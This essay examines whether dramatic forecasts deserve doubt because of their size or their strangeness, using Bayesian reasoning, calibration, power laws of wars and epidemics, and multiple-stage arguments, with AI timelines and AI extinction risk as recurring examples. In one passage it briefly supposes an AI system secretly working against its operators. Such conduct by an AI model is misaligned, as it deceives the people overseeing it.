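# Does a Huge Consequence Make an Event Less Likely? The Absurdity Heuristic in Forecasting

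## Two reasons people give for doubting a dramatic forecast

Some forecasts describe events that would change nearly everyone's life, such as a world war, a plague, or a technology as important as the steam engine. Most people who hear such a forecast cannot check its details but still have to decide how far to believe it. Many use a heuristic, a quick rule of thumb that leaves out most of the available information. They may doubt the forecast because the change would be so large, or because it sounds so strange. People often express both doubts together, but the two have different grounds and are mistaken in different circumstances.

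People doubt forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) for both reasons. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its expected dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

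Some people argue that a forecast event probably won't happen because it would change everything. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky described this objection while defending an earlier forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who object this way point out that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. AI that automated science might push growth to 100 per cent a year or more, and "the world simply doesn't change that fast". Karnofsky called this perspective reasonable but ultimately disagreed with it.

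The other reason people give is that the forecast is absurd. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, whose subtitle refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Sometimes people laugh instead of replying. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, recalls asking about "existential risk" activists at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, and the audience laughing at the question.

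Many sceptics also examine how the predicted event would happen. Marcus asks how a machine would actually kill everyone, and finds the published accounts weak. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects as a physicist that moving enough material across the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. Whether or not these arguments succeed, they rely on neither rule of thumb.

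### Size and strangeness

The consequence heuristic is the practice of thinking an event less likely because its effects would be large. The practice has no settled name, and "consequence heuristic" is a label used here for convenience. The internet slang phrase "nothing ever happens" comes close, and Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often* calls it a modestly viral meme. The betting site Polymarket has run a market on it, in which traders at one point put the chance that "nothing" would happen in May at 78 per cent.

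The absurdity heuristic, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky analysed in 2007, is the practice of judging a claim improbable because it does not resemble what one takes to be normal. Size does not come into it. A claim can be strange and trivial, or familiar and enormous, so the two heuristics sort events differently:

| | Small effects | Large effects |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of event | A train runs late | A great war; a pandemic |
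| Strange kind of event | A little blue man walks down the street | AI causes human extinction |

Nobody doubts a forecast of a late train for either reason, since late trains are familiar and have small consequences. The little blue man in Yudkowsky's example would also leave the world much as it was, and people disbelieve in him only because he is unlike anything they have met.

Covid-19 was a large but familiar kind of event, since everyone in January 2020 knew what a pandemic was. Still, on 31 January the news site Vox tweeted that the new virus would not become a deadly pandemic. On 20 February a panel of superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, gave only a 3 per cent chance of more than 200,000 cases within a month, but the count did pass that number. Alexander (2020), in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, describes the public as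 refusing to entertain the idea that a pandemic "might arise and change everything" until proof arrived. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the consequence heuristic. SARS, swine flu and Ebola had all raised alarms and then faded, so a forecaster could have reached a low number by counting past scares, without considering how much a pandemic would change.

With extinction caused by AI, a flat "no" could come from either heuristic or from both. Changing one feature at a time helps to tell them apart. Suppose the doubter hears instead that an AI system will secretly work against its operators for an afternoon and do no damage. If the doubt disappears, the size of the outcome probably caused it; otherwise the strangeness of the event probably did. We could also keep the size and change the cause to nuclear war, which is easy to picture. The test is rough, because a smaller event may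 deserve a higher probability. Large wars and epidemics, for example, are rarer than small ones, in a pattern that statisticians call a power law.

Normalcy bias, which is related to these heuristics, is the tendency to underestimate both the chance and the harm of a disaster because people struggle to imagine what they have never experienced. Another related term, the more recent "implausibility heuristic", means judging a scenario less likely the more it differs from the present world, which conflates the size of a change with its strangeness.

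### What a low starting point can and cannot do

Probability theory can describe what both heuristics do. *Rock is Strong* quotes at length Alexander's thought experiment about a security guard at a dull shop that burglars break into once every decade or two. The guard hears a noise now and then, and it is always the wind.

Suppose burglars come to a shop once in twenty years and the guard hears one odd noise a week. Then about one noise in 1,000 is a burglar. That figure is a base rate, which is how often something has happened within a chosen set of comparable cases. The set is called the reference class, and here it is all the odd noises at the shop. Without other information, the guard should use the base rate as the prior, the probability given to a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it.

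Tonight the noise is breaking glass. Say that breaking glass is 100 times more probable if there is a burglar than if there is not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, written in odds, combines it with the prior by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a burglar are about 1 to 1,000. The breaking glass multiplies them by 100, giving odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 per cent. If the guard then hears footsteps, and footsteps after breaking glass are 20 times more probable with a burglar than without, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent, and a burglar becomes the best explanation.

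Both heuristics affect the prior. The listener starts with a low probability because the event would be huge or because it sounds bizarre, and there is nothing wrong with starting low. Karnofsky interprets the reaction "that's too wild" this way. A founder who promises to build the next Google belongs to a reference class of perhaps millions of startups, almost none of which became anything like Google. The founder therefore bears a burden of proof, and can try to meet it by showing what makes this company different. The mistake is to reject the claim on the low prior alone, without considering the likelihood ratio. Karnofsky objects that most versions of the reaction are too general, because someone who demands overwhelming evidence for every wild-sounding claim will also reject true ones.

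The choice of reference class can settle the answer before any evidence comes in. An economy that doubles every year looks like a radical break from the past two centuries of steady growth. Over the whole of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection that Karnofsky cites extends this long trend to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model behind the projection fits the past imperfectly, and researchers dispute whether the record shows a sustained acceleration. But anyone who objects that the world does not change that fast has chosen the shorter record and needs to justify that choice.

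### When a heuristic becomes a bias

A guard who attributes every noise to the wind is right about 999 times in 1,000, so the heuristic is a fairly good one. A heuristic becomes a bias only when its errors lean in one direction in the setting where people use it, and a single miss is little evidence of that. Alexander points out that the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29 per cent chance just before Trump won the presidency in 2016, and that superforecasters gave Brexit 23 per cent just before Britain voted for it. Events with a 23 per cent chance should happen nearly one time in four.

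A run of forecasts can expose a bias. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70 per cent of the things a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70 per cent come true. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, another of Alexander's essays, proposes calibration as a check on one's own sense of the absurd. If a third of the things a person rated at 1 per cent have happened, that person is dismissing ideas too soon.

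Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. A guard who gives every noise, even breaking glass, a 0.1 per cent chance of being a burglar will be almost perfectly calibrated over a career but no help when a burglar does come. A good overall score can also hide poor forecasts on one kind of question. *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* accepts that expecting things to carry on roughly as before is a sensible default for most questions on most days, but argues that the default fails where history offers no close comparison. Those cases also have the fewest past results to check forecasts against. If 100 independent forecasts of catastrophe each had a 1 per cent chance of coming true, all of them would still fail 37 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent each, all of them would fail 90 per cent of the time. A run of 100 failures therefore favours the lower figure, but only by a factor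 of about two and a half.

### Likelihood, a hearing and preparation

Someone who rejects a dramatic forecast may be judging how likely the event is, whether the claim is worth considering, or how much to prepare, and these judgments can differ.

People can't investigate every claim, so they have to use the absurdity heuristic to some extent when deciding which ones deserve attention. Alexander's essay on Neom defends an earlier post that mocked a Saudi plan for a skyscraper about as long as Ireland. Suppose a critic shows that the building would cost ten times its budget. The argument still assumes that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. The critic could research that too, but would then be assuming that no one in Saudi Arabia is hiding a revolutionary building technology. Every argument eventually rests on a premise that seems too silly to dispute, and the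 practical problem is deciding where to stop. Alexander thinks stopping early is fair when the whole audience already agrees, but unfair when there are people on both sides. As a young reader, Alexander looked for rebuttals to a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception and found only mockery.

It also helps to ask why a claim has come up. The idea that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 is not worth considering, since nothing singled that number out. Neom was worth some thought because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it. The claim about AI and extinction is also worth considering, because somebody close to the technology had a reason to raise it. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.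 His figure may be wrong, and Marcus doubts that people at these companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field.

The size of a possible event should affect how people prepare for it, and a larger consequence is a reason to take a forecast seriously. The usual rule is to multiply likelihood by impact. An article in UnHerd gives the example of Russian roulette, which people decline to play despite an 83 per cent chance of being unharmed. Similarly, a guard who hears breaking glass should get up and look, even if the odds are ten to one against a burglar. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Alexander reports a survey about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that a future technology will revive them. Regular users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for the service, put the chance of success at 12 per cent. A comparison group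 with no interest in signing up put it at 15 per cent. Alexander allows that both figures may be far too high, but the forum users were no more optimistic than the comparison group and differed from them in how much they valued a small chance of success.

The same separation is possible with the 2027 forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving that year at under 50 per cent, but still holds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the event comes later. Preparation has downsides, and people who act on small chances will often act unnecessarily. In 2014, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control warned of up to a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, and about 30,000 occurred. But the consequence heuristic, applied strictly enough, removes the question of preparation. If someone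 halves the probability each time the stakes double, likelihood times impact never changes, so they will prepare no more for the end of civilisation than for a burglary.

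## How the absurdity heuristic works and when it fails

A claim can sound absurd before the listener has considered any evidence for it. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to explain where that reaction comes from and when it misleads people. Readers objected to his boldest claim, that dismissing forecasts as absurd has worked worse than admitting ignorance, and some of their objections were right.

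### Absurdity as a lack of resemblance

Yudkowsky starts from representativeness, a heuristic that Kahneman and Tversky (1972) had described 35 years earlier in *Subjective Probability*. They proposed that people often judge an event's probability by how well it represents its source. A representative event shares the main features of the population it comes from and looks like something the process behind it would produce.

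They tested the idea mostly on secondary-school students in Israel. One question said that a survey of all the six-child families in a city had found 72 with the birth order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, and asked students to estimate how many had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. A child is about as likely to be a boy as a girl, so the two orders are about equally likely and the best answer is about 72. But 75 of 92 students thought the second order was rarer, and the median estimate was 30. Five boys and one girl do not look like a sample from a population that is half female. Students also rated three boys followed by three girls as less likely than a jumbled order with the same numbers, presumably because it looked too tidy for chance.

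Judging by resemblance can even lead people to the less likely answer. In another question, boys made up 65 per cent of one school programme and 45 per cent of another, and a class picked at random was 55 per cent boys. Most of the students who were asked assigned the class to the first programme because boys were the majority in both that programme and the class, although the second programme was slightly more likely.

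Yudkowsky describes the absurdity heuristic as the mirror image of representativeness, since people who use it treat a lack of resemblance as evidence against an event. His examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. Thinking machines sound much less strange now than they did in 2007.

On Kahneman and Tversky's account, an absurd event could simply be one that ranks lowest on resemblance. Yudkowsky suspects that people also have a separate mental detector for absurdity, because they seem to react more strongly when a strange claim would ruin a plan or suggests a swindle. A report of a little blue man in the street is odd, but it is more alarming to hear that he will catch someone who jumps off a cliff, or bring you a pot of gold in return for your wallet. Yudkowsky had in mind forecasts of future technology, which seemed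 to him to provoke unusually violent objections.

He offers no experiment, and the examples have a simpler explanation. A mistake about the man in the street is harmless while a mistake about the cliff is fatal, so a listener has reason to protest more loudly about the cliff without thinking that claim any less probable. A stranger who wants your wallet also has a motive to lie, which is ordinary evidence against the offer.

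### Three circumstances in which it misleads

Bar-Hillel (2013), in *Studies of representativeness*, describes heuristics as rules of thumb that correlate imperfectly, if at all, with what determines an event's real probability. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone can predict where the correlation will fail, and names three circumstances in which the absurdity heuristic becomes absurdity bias.

In the first case, a person knows the laws that apply but still judges by appearances. A rising object seems absurd to someone who has only watched things like stones and cups fall, but someone who knows why objects fall can work out what a helium balloon will do. A party balloon 30 centimetres across displaces about 17 grams of air. The helium inside weighs between 2 and 3 grams and the rubber perhaps 3 more, so the air pushes the balloon up harder than gravity pulls it down. This calculation does not depend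 on how many balloons the person has seen, and Yudkowsky argues that it should completely override the impression of absurdity. People may still find it hard to trust the calculation until they see the balloon rise. Yudkowsky also mentions the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for promising to send voices across the Atlantic.

Physical laws also give us grounds to keep rejecting some strange claims. Many events of the 20th century would have sounded absurd in the 19th, but as far as Yudkowsky knows, none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already had in 1850. A commenter correctly objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. A law can need revising under conditions that nobody had studied. But a perpetual motion machine built in a garden shed is still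 hopeless, because it would have to break the law under conditions that people have already studied, and that is a better reason to reject it than how absurd it sounds.

How absurd something sounds therefore depends on what the listener knows. In a companion post, *stranger than history*, Yudkowsky imagines a reader in 1901 comparing invented absurdities, such as spankings in place of prison sentences, with true statements, such as a universal speed limit of exactly 670,616,629.2 miles an hour. Commenters pointed out that leading physicists might not have been so shocked. George FitzGerald had proposed in 1889 that moving objects contract, and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed the same in 1892. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky agreed that some specialists often foresee the events that seem most absurd to everyone else. Yudkowsky concludes that "surface absurdity counts for nothing"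 and that judging a future event takes deep technical study.

In the second, broader circumstance, people ignore better information from any kind of abstract evidence, such as statistics, because the conclusion sounds wrong. Yudkowsky's example is a claim from health economics that extra spending on medicine, beyond what people already receive, has no net effect on health. This contradicts the everyday rule that medicine cures. Readers show absurdity bias in this sense if they reject the studies because the result seems ridiculous, but not if they do so after finding faults in the methods.

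One commenter suggested that people side with the impression because absurdity feels like a direct signal, whereas a long abstract argument may hide a mistake. On this view, people who are bad at abstract reasoning have even more reason to distrust such arguments. This caution is often sensible, because someone who accepts every clever argument will believe a good deal of nonsense. The second circumstance therefore applies only when the evidence is more reliable than the impression it contradicts.

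In the third circumstance, there may be no better evidence. The heuristic relies on the future resembling the present on the surface, and over a long enough period it does not. Yudkowsky writes that the future is "unstable in its surface rules over fifty-year intervals". A commenter replied that this skips the interesting question of what stays stable and for how long. Over the 20th century, home appliances and voting laws changed a great deal in many countries, but parents still raised children and governments still collected taxes. A strange forecast about next week deserves more suspicion than one about household machines in 2076, but Yudkowsky gives no general way to tell how much more.

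### Why the future sounds stranger than the past

In a sequel, *Why is the Future So Absurd?* (2007), Yudkowsky suggests several reasons why people do not learn from history that surface rules keep changing. Hindsight makes past changes look predictable. History books focus on the two or three factors that turned out to matter, and readers forget how many others drew attention at the time.

People who read history may also conclude that the world grows less absurd over time, because history moves from conditions that now seem odd, such as most people being peasant farmers and women being unable to vote, to familiar ones. Yudkowsky suggests imagining the changes in reverse, so that all your electrical appliances vanish or you wake up as a peasant. A future as different from the present as the present is from the past would feel at least that strange, even if it were a nicer place to live.

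He also suspects that people who try to picture the future imagine one change, no bigger than the biggest they can remember. He compares them to people on flood plains, who treat the small floods they have seen as an upper limit. But real futures contain many changes at once, so it can be reasonable to doubt each strange forecast and still a mistake to expect that nothing strange will happen. Suppose there are 20 independent, absurd-sounding possibilities, each with a 5 per cent chance. Anyone who bets against a particular one will usually win, but the chance that at least one happens is 64 per cent.

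Yudkowsky offers these as conjectures and measures none of them. People can also be surprised when an expected change does not come. One commenter would once have found it incredible that nobody had been to the Moon since 1972 and that the world still burned fossil fuels on a large scale.

Part of the difficulty is that people confuse what they can imagine with what can happen. Yudkowsky was following up a post by the economist Robin Hanson, *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, which asked whether people overrate or underrate scenarios that come easily to mind. A commenter there described "I can't imagine it" as an argument from a failed search. A failed search is some evidence that the thing is not there, but its strength depends on how hard the person looked, so laughing at a forecast within a second is very weak evidence against it.

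### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy means spreading probability as evenly as possible, as someone with no information would. On this reading, people who dismissed forecasts as absurd would have scored better by giving each yes-or-no forecast a 50 per cent chance.

The logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, can test this. A forecaster's penalty depends on the probability they gave to what actually happened:

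penalty = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Saying 50 per cent always costs exactly 1 point. Suppose a second forecaster gives every absurd claim a 1 per cent chance. Each claim that proves false costs this forecaster only 0.014 points, but each one that comes true costs 6.64. If a share *q* of the dismissed claims come true, the dismissive forecaster does worse than the coin-tosser when

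6.64*q* + 0.014(1 − *q*) > 1

which means when *q* is above about 15 per cent. With 100 dismissed claims, of which 10 come true, the dismissive forecaster loses about 68 points and the coin-tosser loses 100. With 15 true claims the dismissive forecaster loses about 101. The threshold falls as the dismissals become more confident:

| Probability given to each dismissed claim | Penalty if the claim comes true | Share that must come true before "50 per cent" scores better |
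|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.3 | 27 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 6.6 | 15 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10.0 | 10 per cent |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 5 per cent |

For Yudkowsky's claim to hold, a fairly large share of absurd-sounding predictions must have come true. The surprises he has in mind are a poor guide to that share because they all happened, so anyone who had dismissed them would have scored terribly. One commenter called this "a highly self-selected sample" and doubted the claim would hold for all the predictions people made in 1900. Another cited Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. A third, writing under *stranger than history*, argued that most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly.

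Nobody in the exchange produced a count. The first commenter mentioned a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which were nearly right, but this was from memory, and someone had probably screened out forecasts that seemed absurd before they were printed.

A commenter who defended Yudkowsky imagined a forecaster who gives absurd claims a 1 per cent chance when 10 per cent of them are true. This forecaster gives each true claim a tenth of the probability it should get, and the commenter correctly argued that the small gains on the nine false claims do not make up for this. If one claim in ten is true, the forecaster gives the actual results about a quarter of the probability that someone who said 10 per cent each time would have given them. That is still more than nine times the probability given by someone who said 50 per cent each time. Dismissing claims too confidently therefore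 makes forecasts less accurate, but it can still be better than having no opinion.

Yudkowsky may have been referring to whole courses of events rather than individual predictions, since he wrote that the heuristic "ruled out the actual outcomes", and the actual outcome of a century is a whole course of events. Imagine 100 possible futures. Someone who knows nothing gives each of them 1 per cent. Someone else dismisses 90 as absurd, gives them 1 per cent in total, and divides the rest among the ten familiar ones. On average, the second person scores worse than the first if the real future is among the 90 more than about a third of the time. That could easily happen if most centuries contain at least one development that seemed absurd beforehand. So the claim is plausible for pictures of a whole century, but probably false for individual predictions unless the person dismissing them was close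 to certain.

### How much strangeness can count

One of the objectors later said that "absurd" can mean either that a claim looks implausible on the surface or that its probability is tiny, below one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The commenter thought that surface implausibility is some evidence against a forecast, but agreed that it can never by itself justify such a tiny probability for a claim about the distant future.

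Sounding absurd counts against a forecast if false forecasts sound absurd more often than true ones do. Suppose 80 per cent of false forecasts and 40 per cent of true ones sound absurd. The likelihood ratio is then 40 to 80, so sounding absurd halves the odds that a forecast is true. A forecast that had a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, falls to odds of 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. That drop is large enough to matter, but the forecast could still come true.

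There is also a limit to how much sounding absurd can lower a forecast's odds. False forecasts cannot sound absurd more than 100 per cent of the time, so if 40 per cent of true forecasts sound absurd, sounding absurd can lower the odds by a factor of at most 2.5. For absurdity alone to reduce an even chance to one in a million, no more than about one true forecast in a million could sound absurd. That might hold for claims about what is in the next room, but if Yudkowsky is right that surface rules rarely last fifty years, far more of the true forecasts over that period would sound absurd.

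A forecast may still deserve a very low probability for other reasons. Most detailed predictions are false, whether or not they sound strange, because their details can be wrong in so many ways. A forecast can also conflict with a well-tested law. A critic who has either of these reasons can state it, and both are better reasons for doubt than absurdity.

This makes "surface absurdity counts for nothing" too strong, though the advice to study the technical details is good. The *Absurdity Heuristic* entry (2021) on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, describes the heuristic more generously, as normally very useful for detecting nonsense. Another commenter reserves "absurd" for claims that contradict a principle on which a whole system of thought depends. The commenter argues that people should consider evidence for such a claim slowly and explicitly, because they will be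 strongly tempted to dismiss it.

### Where to stop questioning

Yudkowsky's first two circumstances help people who already have solid evidence to weigh against their first impression. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander complains that these circumstances do little to help a person thinking alone, who has to decide whether to look for such evidence at all.

Alexander's argument about the Saudi skyscraper, in which every premise rests on another that seems too silly to dispute, also applies to private thought. People have to question some of their assumptions to keep an open mind, but they would never reach a conclusion if they questioned all of them. Unless they are working in a formal system with stated axioms, they have to trust their intuition somewhere. But this seems to excuse the man who wrongly dismisses evolution without further thought because he finds it ridiculous that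 monkeys could turn into humans, since he is also trusting his intuition.

Stopping once the audience agrees does not solve this problem, because that is a rule for writing and speaking. Alexander worries that the rule may even do harm, since readers who already thought the skyscraper was a bad idea might count a mocking blog post as further evidence, even though its author had investigated no more than they had.

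Alexander offers "parts of a mediocre answer", one of which is calibration practice. This works well where results arrive quickly, but a person who practises on next month's news learns little about forecasting 2076, where Yudkowsky expects the heuristic to be at its worst.

Another is to listen when a trusted critic asks you to look again. Alexander is reluctant to rely on this because it assumes that somebody else has been less lazy. He compares it to telling a child with a maths problem to ask a grown-up. But he thinks that anyone who can reconsider a dismissal when a trusted person presents the facts is doing better than 99.9 per cent of people.

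The critics need a source of facts, so Alexander also suggests that everyone occasionally investigate something they feel sure about. If one in 100 of your certainties is false and you check two a year, you should expect to wait about 50 years to find your first error. A thousand people checking different beliefs at the same rate would together find about 20 errors a year, but this helps only if they tell each other and are believed.

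The last suggestion is to ask why a claim reached you in the first place. A critic of Neom, for example, has to explain why the Saudi government would back an impossible building. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are too frightened to disagree. He admits that this is nearly the same as Bulverism, which means explaining why opponents believe something instead of showing that it is false. He hates Bulverism and thinks it always fails. Almost any claim can be dismissed this way, since almost everyone who makes one has some motive.

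Later events have supported Alexander's dismissal of The Line, the Neom skyscraper. In October 2026, Reuters reported in Gulf Times' *Saudi Arabia quietly shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue* that the head of the Saudi wealth fund behind Neom had confirmed the building was no longer a priority. He denied that any project had been cancelled, but two sources said the World Cup stadium planned for the building had been shelved indefinitely. The kingdom was also short of money and under attack in the Iran war, though its wealth fund had begun turning away from such giant projects the year before. Alexander mocked the building without estimating its cost or whether the Saudis could keep paying for it, so his success is weak evidence of how far to trust similar dismissals.

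## When size is evidence against an event, and when it is not

The size of an event can be a better reason for doubt than its strangeness. Records show that large wars and epidemics are rarer than small ones, and there are also reasons to distrust some of the stories, people and estimates behind forecasts of huge events. The consequence heuristic is sound when one of these reasons applies, but only as far as that reason lowers the probability.

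### Larger events of the same kind are rarer

Part of the heuristic follows from logic. Any war that kills at least a million soldiers also kills at least 100,000, so a war of the larger size cannot be more probable. Forecasters need records of past wars to estimate how much less probable it is.

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied wars in the middle of the 20th century, argued that their sizes follow a power law:

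P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^(−α)

X is the size of a war, and x_min is the smallest size at which the law holds. The formula gives the share of wars above that minimum with size x or more. The exponent α describes how quickly wars become rarer as their size increases. A war ten times larger is 10^α times rarer, whether the comparison starts from 10,000 deaths or from a million.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the law on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit it well, with α at about 0.53. Clauset gives the exponent as 1.53 because he uses another form of the law, which describes the density of wars at a given size. The exponent in that form is always larger by one. Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, complain that readers of some papers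 have to guess which form is being used.

With α at 0.53, a war ten times larger is only about 3.4 times rarer. The Second World War, with 16.6 million recorded battle deaths, was over 2,000 times larger than the smallest war in the group, but under the law a war of that size is only about 60 times rarer. Clauset estimated that a war that large occurs every 161 years on average, assuming the process that produces wars does not change.

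These figures are surprising because most familiar quantities behave differently. Clauset imagines a United States where heights follow a power law with the same average as now. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass short ones for a long time and might conclude that giants do not exist.

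Wars reach such different sizes because fighting can escalate. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Overall, a civil war was about as likely to become ten or a hundred times deadlier in the following year as to become that much less deadly. A few such jumps can turn a small conflict into an enormous one. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Under the power law, a war between states that has killed a million soldiers has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching 10 million deaths, the same chance that a war with 10,000 deaths has of reaching 100,000.

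Epidemics follow a similar pattern. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the intensity of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. For the more intense ones, they found an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times rarer. At the recent rate of outbreaks, they expect one as intense as Covid-19 about every 59 years. The 1918 Spanish flu was about 17 times as intense, but they expect one like it every 400 years, which is only about seven times rarer.

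For some kinds of event, rarity grows in proportion to size. Corral and González found that the energies of fireballs, which are asteroids and comets burning up in the atmosphere, have an α of roughly 1, though with a large uncertainty. If α is 1 for accidents that each kill at least one person, then out of 1,000 such accidents, about 900 kill fewer than 10 people, 90 kill between 10 and 100, and 9 kill between 100 and 1,000. The average accident in these groups kills about 2.6, 26 and 256 people, so each group adds about 2,300 deaths. Each tenfold range of size therefore contributes the same expected harm, even though its events are ten times rarer than those in the range below.

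| Exponent α | How much rarer a tenfold larger event is | Expected harm from the next tenfold band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (wars between states) | 3.4 times | 3 times as much |
| 0.71 (epidemics) | 5 times | 2 times as much |
| 1 (fireballs, roughly) | 10 times | The same |
| 2 (invented example) | 100 times | One tenth as much |

Someone who halves the probability each time the stakes double is assuming a power law with an exponent of 1. For wars and epidemics, probability falls more slowly than that as the death toll rises, and most of the expected deaths come from the few largest events. This pattern must end at some size, if only because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

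Nobody can be sure where a power law stops holding, because the largest events have the fewest examples. Corral and González found that earthquakes worldwide follow one power law up to about magnitude 7.6 and a steeper one above it, so a forecaster who extended the first would expect too many giant earthquakes. Insurers have the same problem with cyberattacks. One dataset of cyber catastrophes held only six events from a decade, too few to fit any law, so *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fits one to smaller incidents and uses it to estimate the chance of a $100 billion loss, which nobody has yet seen. Even good instruments can disagree about how often an event happens, and *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) reports that for objects about ten metres across, the impact rate observed by sensors and the rate astronomers infer from telescopes differ about tenfold.

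A law that describes the sizes of events also leaves out how often they happen. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold in the record that Marani and colleagues used. They estimate that the world could expect an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu every 91 years in 1918 and every 400 years now, even though the law for sizes was the same.

The exponents differ from one kind of event to another. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) gives 0.3 to 0.5 for the areas of wildfires and about 2.75 for the sizes of objects orbiting the Earth. A general election affects many more people than a burglary, but it is far easier to predict because the law requires one. So the size of a predicted event is evidence against it mainly when the forecaster knows what kind of event it is and has a record of how sizes vary within that kind.

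### A large change may need many steps

Some large changes can happen only if a long series of other things happens first. A founder who wants to replace a city's cars with flying taxis needs a working aircraft, a permit, investors, pilots, places to land and much else. Suppose there are ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all ten succeed is

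0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. A listener who agrees that every step is likely may not notice how unlikely the whole plan is.

The condition "once the earlier ones have succeeded" is easy to forget. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that forecasters have to multiply conditional probabilities. At a late step, they should imagine a world in which all the earlier steps succeeded and ask what else would be true in it.

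Yudkowsky's example was a forecast from August 2015, in which Nate Silver listed six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, or a little under 2 per cent for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. Even chances at the last two would have given him a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, but *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that prediction markets gave him 75 per cent. The low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. Silver's more likely mistake was to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each of the others.

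NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking Nate Silver on Trump* objects that Silver treated the stages as independent, and notes that every other candidate also faced difficulties. If 16 candidates each had to win six coin tosses, their chances would add up to only 25 per cent, although the party was going to nominate somebody. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

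Correlation between steps can greatly change the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose all ten of the founder's steps depend on how well the aircraft works. There is a 60 per cent chance that it works very well, in which case each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time. Otherwise each step succeeds 53 per cent of the time. Each step taken alone still has an 80 per cent chance, but the chance that all ten succeed is now about 49 per cent instead of 11. One step can also make another less likely to succeed, for example if the money spent on the aircraft leaves nothing for landing sites, and then the overall chance may be below 11 per cent.

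An outcome may also have several routes to it. If five independent routes each have an 11 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them works is about 44 per cent. Showing that one detailed story is unlikely therefore doesn't show that its ending is unlikely. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people can inflate a probability by listing many routes and slightly overrating each, just as they can deflate one by listing many steps and underrating each. The routes may also share an obstacle, such as a city ban on flying taxis that blocks all five designs for one.

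The number of steps needed for a prediction to come true depends on the event and on how much detail the forecaster adds. The event's size is not a reliable guide to that number. A large asteroid only has to be on the wrong path to destroy a city. A prediction of what a stranger will eat, wear and say at lunch tomorrow has to be right about many details, even though the lunch would change almost nothing.

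### People hear a biased selection of huge claims

People mostly hear about possible events through claims that somebody chose to make and others chose to repeat, so they rarely see a random sample. A person who invents a story to get money or attention can make it as big as they like, and a journalist has more reason to report a cure for cancer than a slightly better bandage. If this happens often, a larger share of huge claims than of modest ones will be false.

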